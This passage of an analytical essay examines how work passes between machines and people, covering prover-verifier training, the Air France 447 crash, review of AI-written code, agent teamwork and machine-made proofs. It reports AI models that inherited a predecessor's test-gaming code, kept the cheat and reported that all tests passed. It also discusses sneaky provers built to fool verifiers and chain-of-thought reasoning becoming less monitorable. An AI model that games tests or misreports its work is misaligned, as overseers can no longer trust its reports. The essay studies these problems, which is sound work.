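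*MechELK* (2026) locates parts of a network that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the output, and amplifies them. It reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. To rely on that figure, a user would also need to know how often the method reports knowledge that the model doesn't have. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model to answer for evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it can then extrapolate to an ideal one.

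This work shows that models can contain usable knowledge that isn't stated in their output. But researchers can score such an experiment only if they know the hidden fact themselves, and the fact is typically easy to express in human terms, such as whether the user is a woman. Success in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would recover the idea behind a superhuman plan. For a harder test, experimenters could train a reporter on amateurs' judgements of chess positions, then test it on positions that amateurs misjudge and AlphaZero does not. A human simulator would repeat the amateurs' mistakes.

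### Movements that reveal a goal

If explanations are hard to trust, a developer can instead train the machine to act in ways that people can follow without them. Robotics researchers began with simple movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movements from legible ones. A movement is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the movement.

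The best movement for predictability can be a poor choice for legibility, and vice versa. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the cup on the right when there is another on the left. The predictable path is straight, but at first it looks much like the path to the left-hand cup. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* shows a legible path that swings out to the right, which makes the goal clear early.

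A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose people expect a straight start 50% of the time if the arm is heading for the right-hand cup and 40% of the time if it is heading for the left. They expect a wide swing to the right 10% of the time for the right-hand cup and 1% for the left. If both cups are equally likely beforehand, a straight start raises the observer's confidence that the arm is heading for the right-hand cup only to 56%. The swing raises it to 91%, even though people expect it less often.

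Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's movements helped people read its intention, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the movements confused people and their confidence dropped. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that predictable and legible movements improved performance and made collaboration more fluent when people worked with a robot on a physical task.

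A machine's movement can show a person which goal it has chosen, as in the game with the star and the triangle, but it can't show whether a superhuman planner's plan will work.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to write solutions whose correctness is easy to check. This model, the *prover*, solves school-level maths problems. A much smaller model, the *verifier*, estimates whether each solution is right. In most of the experiments, the verifier was trained with between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute.

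The prover earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the *helpful* role and with wrong ones when it plays the *sneaky* role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on examples that include the latest tricks, so the sneaky prover has to find others. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting the helpful prover's solutions (*completeness*) and rejecting every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (*soundness*).

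Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but people found its solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

To see whether people benefited, the researchers gave human checkers 45 seconds per solution. They first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. It solved many more problems than before, but its solutions grew longer, tried several approaches to the same question and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

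People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, it solved more problems than the original model, but its solutions were only about as easy to check. The checkers were limited by time rather than ability, since most adults can do school maths, so the result may not carry over to problems that a person couldn't solve in a week.

People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws. If the finding holds, the same training that produces clear solutions also produces a model good at writing wrong solutions that look clear.

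### What checkability costs

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on the checker. Suppose people misjudge a share e of the helpful prover's solutions and 2e of the other prover's, and that they are equally accurate on right and wrong solutions. The share of all solutions that are wrong but get past them is then the same for both provers:

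0.4 × e = 0.2 × 2e.

They accept correct solutions 0.6 × (1 − e) of the time with the helpful prover and 0.8 × (1 − 2e) of the time with the other. The second number is larger whenever e is below 20%. On these assumptions, a reasonably careful checker would do better with the less readable prover, because that prover makes fewer mistakes.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Legibility fell most on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, so people probably missed a larger share of its wrong solutions than usual. The calculation also assumes that the model's errors are unintentional, but checkability matters more when a model might be trying to mislead.

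Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They first train a *solver* purely for accuracy, then a *translator* that must rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form and keep the solver's answer. Their models were much smaller than OpenAI's. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a prover trained by a method similar to the original reached 22.3%.

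This suggests that much of the tax came from using one text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee say it may also have arisen because the older kind of prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did no tests with people, so we don't know whether human checkers would find the translations easier to judge.

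The translator is "faithful" only in that it gives the solver's answer, and it may reach that answer through reasoning the solver never used. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who first thought of it, and a program can check a proof written in a formal language. Kirchner and colleagues accept the same limit. They aim to let people judge whether a solution is correct, whatever reasoning produced it.

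Checking can therefore avoid the problem of the reporter, but only in some fields. The training needs problems with known answers and reasons that can be put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give recognising a face as an example where the reasons can't be. The skill-compatibility experiments with Maia measured a different task, continuing an unfinished solution rather than checking a finished one.

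Dividing the work also leaves the solver's own reasoning as hard to read as before, which matters to anyone who monitors it for signs that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than before, so developers can't count on readable reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the reasoning itself to be clear could reduce accuracy and make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

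## What goes wrong when machines hand work to people outside games?

Outside games, a failed handoff seldom has a single cause. The person taking over may misunderstand the situation, but they may also be distracted, out of practice or short of time to act. Accounts of accidents often don't distinguish between these causes, although they need different remedies. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly by hand needs practice, not a clearer display, but more practice won't help a code reviewer who has 40 changes to read by evening.

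A rough way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether telling the person the one fact they were missing would have fixed the problem. If so, the cause was mainly a mismatched model.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air-safety investigator, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders.

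The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet, and the automatic throttle was reducing engine thrust because the crew had just chosen a slightly lower speed. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after ten past two, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and both automatic systems disconnected.

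The copilots took over an aircraft that was still flyable but needed immediate attention. It was rolling to the right, and its engines were running at 84% when level flight needed 95%. One display falsely showed the speed dropping from 275 knots to 60. The flight controls had switched from their normal mode, which protects against stalling, to one that does not. A cockpit screen listed messages about the faults but gave no procedure to follow.

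An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot at the controls raised it to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague called out the loss of airspeed readings and the new control mode, saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose somewhat. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he pulled the nose up again. The warning sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet before it fell, and it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

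BEA infers what the copilot believed from a few remarks and how he moved the controls, so its conclusions are tentative. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The airflow was noisy, the airframe was shaking, and an arrow on his display indicated acceleration. He said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the air brakes. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. That belief was reasonable in the normal control mode but dangerous in the new one, much as the workers' old rule about Marvin's errors became harmful after the update.

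Some instruments made the confusion worse. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and then came back set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Later, when the wings were at an extreme angle, the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings returned and the warning started again.

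Inattention before the handoff explains little of this. About two minutes earlier, the copilots had changed course, probably to avoid bad weather, and they had already warned the cabin crew of turbulence. Their attention may have been a problem after the handoff, when an alarm other than the stall warning sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The investigators could not rule out that the crew never identified the stall warning.

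The crew had little time, but enough to recover the aircraft. According to the investigation, lowering the nose could have returned it to safe flight even nine seconds into the continuous warning. A minute later, only a determined crew with a good grasp of the situation might have recovered it.

Lost skill is harder to tell apart from false belief. Pilots learn to recover from a stall early in their training and rarely experience one afterwards. Their courses also taught them the danger of flying too fast but didn't let them experience it, and BEA notes that pilots wrongly associate shaking with excess speed. A copilot who had felt a high-altitude stall in a good simulator might have recognised this one.

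The fact the copilot lacked was probably that the plane was stalling, since the response to a stall was simple. But telling him what to do apparently wasn't enough. His colleague gave no reason for the requests to descend, and the copilot abandoned the descent when the warning sounded.

The mismatch also differs from the one in chess, because the autopilot's plan, to stay at 35,000 feet, was easy to understand. The copilots misjudged the state of the aircraft and what its controls would now allow, and an explanation of the autopilot's strategy would not have corrected either error.

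### Drivers who have to take over

A driver has less time to take over from an automated system than a pilot in cruise. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres every second, so a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 167 metres before taking control.

*Takeover time*, the usual measure of such a handoff, runs from the car's request until the driver first steers or brakes. It includes the time to look up, reach the controls and work out what is wrong, so a long takeover time doesn't show which step caused the delay. A short one can also mislead, because a person can take control before understanding the problem. Flight 447 would score well on this measure because the copilot said "I have the controls" as soon as the automatic systems disconnected.

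A display of what the car expects, such as a warning that the lane markings end in 200 metres, should help drivers work out what is wrong but do little for those who have to put down a phone first. Experimenters could separate confusion from distraction as causes of delay by giving the display to half the drivers who were watching the road and half of those who were not. If the watchful drivers responded faster with the display, a mismatch between their model and the car's would account for part of their delay. The experiment should also record whether each driver's first action was the right one.

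Extra information may not help unless it is the right kind. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, cite research in which explanations and decision aids did not reliably help people tell when a system would fail, and sometimes led them to rely on it too much. They contrast this with aircrews and surgical trauma teams, whose members share expectations about roles and procedures and so can anticipate a handoff.

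### Code that people approve without comment

A code reviewer is in no physical danger and can usually spend an hour on a difficult change. If reviewers still fail to understand machine-written code, the need to react in a split second can't be the reason.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges them into the product. Ten months later the developers had reached the target, and the company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written.

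| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The researchers' cautious estimate is that it raised a developer's output about 1.5 times.

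The number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the share of changes with no human reviewer rose from 11% to 32%, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have run short of time, because their capacity for careful review was fixed and the extra changes exceeded it.

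He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

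The merge and revert rates are almost no evidence of whether reviewers understood the code. The merge rate would be high whether reviewers approved everything unread or studied every line of good code. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of patching it. If the code works, nobody has to understand it until a customer needs something different or the system fails in an unfamiliar way. The developers then take over from the machine, and the study didn't measure how well they coped.

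One comparison hints that AI-written changes are harder to read. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more comments. However, developers may have given AI the more complicated jobs. A more direct test would be to ask reviewers, a week after they approved a change, to predict what the code does with an unusual input, and to compare their accuracy on AI-written and human-written changes. Giving some reviewers twice as long to review would show how much of any gap came from haste.

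Studies of other projects suggest that the pattern varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI and finds that the share of changes reviewed by people was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific users of AI may account for most of it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes written by AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, unlike at the company with the target, but that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones did. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

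### Agents that do well alone and badly together

Language-model agents don't get tired or lose their skills between tasks, so their failed handoffs are easier to interpret. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each agent in a pair saw a map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to discuss the route in their own words and agree on every move.

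A pair's score was the share of the shortest route it had completed. A pair that stopped two steps from the goal on an eight-step route scored 0.75. To check that the split map was not the problem, the researchers also gave both halves to a single agent. Most models could solve at least part of the maze that way, but almost all did significantly worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves.

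In one failed pair, the first agent gave positions as row and column without explaining that, and the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same either way. The agents had the same training and abilities but still ended up with different maps, which one sentence explaining the coordinate order would have prevented.

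When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 if the weaker model did. In a further test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a copy of the weaker model took its place, and that one message raised the final score substantially. When two weak models began and o3 stepped in later, it helped less the longer they had been talking. The researchers think the stronger model tends to imitate the style of the conversation it joins, including its vagueness.

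In the chess experiments, by contrast, a strong player's moves could leave a weak partner worse off. The results differ because the stronger partners left different things behind. Leela leaves a position, whose value depends on who plays on from it, whereas o3 left a coordinate system and a clear description of its half of the map, which made the weaker model's remaining task easier. A surgeon's notes can help the next shift in the same way, even if the operation was beyond the reader's abilities.

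People who work with language models often have to establish a shared understanding of the task themselves. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*. The paper describes users who work out what the model has misunderstood, restore the missing assumptions and steer it back to the task. Some teams ask the model to restate its assumptions before it continues. The interviews don't measure how much this helps, but the maze results give a reason to do it.

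The models tested in the mazes are now old. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 240 tasks drawn from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems. In each test, a scripted teammate or an earlier model caused trouble, for instance by withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with extra reasoning, scored highest, at 82.2 out of 100.

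In the takeover tasks, a model inherited work in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. It had to check the work, repair it and report the problem. The leading models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code.

Across all 18 models, the model had recognised the problem in at least 61% of failed takeovers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, inherited a line of code whose only purpose was to pass a faulty test. It called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

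In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. Test tampering by the earlier model then survived in only 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, but code it had written to suit a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. A handoff can therefore fail even when the new model is shown what its predecessor changed.

Workload affected the models as well. In 92% of runs on a quiet simulated day and 72% on a busy one, three leading models acted on a need that no one had been assigned to handle. So something like inattention occurs in machines too, but the benchmark can't show how a person would do in the partners' place, because the partners were all programs and scripts.

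### Proofs that are certain and not yet understood

In mathematics, a person can receive a result that is certainly correct and still have no idea why it is true. The certainty comes from a *proof assistant*, a program, such as the widely used Lean, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The proof's author, human or machine, has to write out every step in a formal language.

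A simple theorem shows the difference between checking and understanding. The first n odd numbers add up to n². To prove this formally, it is enough to check that it holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². Lean would accept this proof, and many students can follow it but still find the result mysterious. They see the reason when they arrange dots in a square, because each new odd number forms an L-shaped border that enlarges the square by one row and one column.

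The check also covers only the statement in the file. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean and leaves out a condition, the program may certify a different theorem from the one intended. A mathematician still has to read the definitions, though that can be far less work than reading the proof.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions that an unreleased model had found. In a statement quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that the model then wrote the Lean proofs. The company took responsibility for the results being correct and credited the arguments to the model. In October it released 722 more manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

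The summer release also included the model's own account of how it reached its results. The software developer Willison (2026) points out that the model wrote this account from its unpublished reasoning. Lean can't check such an account. It may report what led to the proof, or it may be a story that a reader would find satisfying, and the proof is equally valid either way.

Mathematicians were already divided before the October release. One writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that they would never trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it, and welcomes proof assistants for that reason. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medalist, warns in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians may lose the direct experience of understanding, a concern that verification doesn't address. Willison describes widespread distress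 among mathematicians online and cites Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote of "a profound spiritual crisis" in an essay written before the ten solutions appeared.

Other mathematicians have built on a machine's work. After an AI system solved a well-known problem associated with Paul Erdős, human researchers needed only a week to adapt the main technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The proof was interpretable by the follow-up standard that Hamade and colleagues applied to chess moves, because the researchers could continue from it to a new result.

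### Could science become illegible?

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter fears that such successes won't last. Carter begins with chess, where players trust engines whose moves they can't fully explain. Chess engines work within fixed rules, but AI systems that do science might go further, because scientific theories can change the concepts people use to describe the world. Earlier changes of this kind, such as germ theory and quantum mechanics, took generations to absorb. Machines might bring about several in a few years, and if they mostly communicate with each other, they would have little reason to express their findings in human terms.

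Useful discoveries could go to waste if people can't understand them. A new drug has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators, all run by people. Carter argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", and wants researchers to build systems specifically to translate machine findings for human scientists.

Carter's own example of metformin weakens the stronger version of this claim. People have taken the drug for diabetes for about 70 years, and scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter replies that it came from a long chain of human research. But a clinical trial, which compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, is just as informative if a machine proposed the molecule. Regulators need to understand the trial, but they can approve a drug without a complete theory of its effects.

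Testing a machine's result is a weaker substitute for understanding it when no trial can cover the cases that matter. An engineer who doesn't know why a new alloy is strong can test it at a hundred temperatures and still be surprised at the next one. People who understand why a result holds can predict where it will stop holding, which they can't do from a record of past successes alone.

The Erdős example suggests that people can learn machine-made ideas quickly, at least when the ideas are close to their own. Language models learn mathematics largely from human writing, so their proofs may use mostly familiar concepts. AlphaZero learned without human examples, and even world champions found only about half of its moves after a lesson. A scientific system that learned mainly from its own experiments might be closer to AlphaZero. If so, the week it took to adapt one proof would be a poor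 guide to how quickly people could learn the system's ideas.

The number of results could make them unreadable to people sooner than alien concepts do. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of the 722 manuscripts, one person would need about 60 years to understand them all. Translation software could shorten that, and training a model to write checkable proofs might help, but someone would still have to decide which results were worth a month of study. The code reviewers were in the same position, and they let most of the extra work through without comment.
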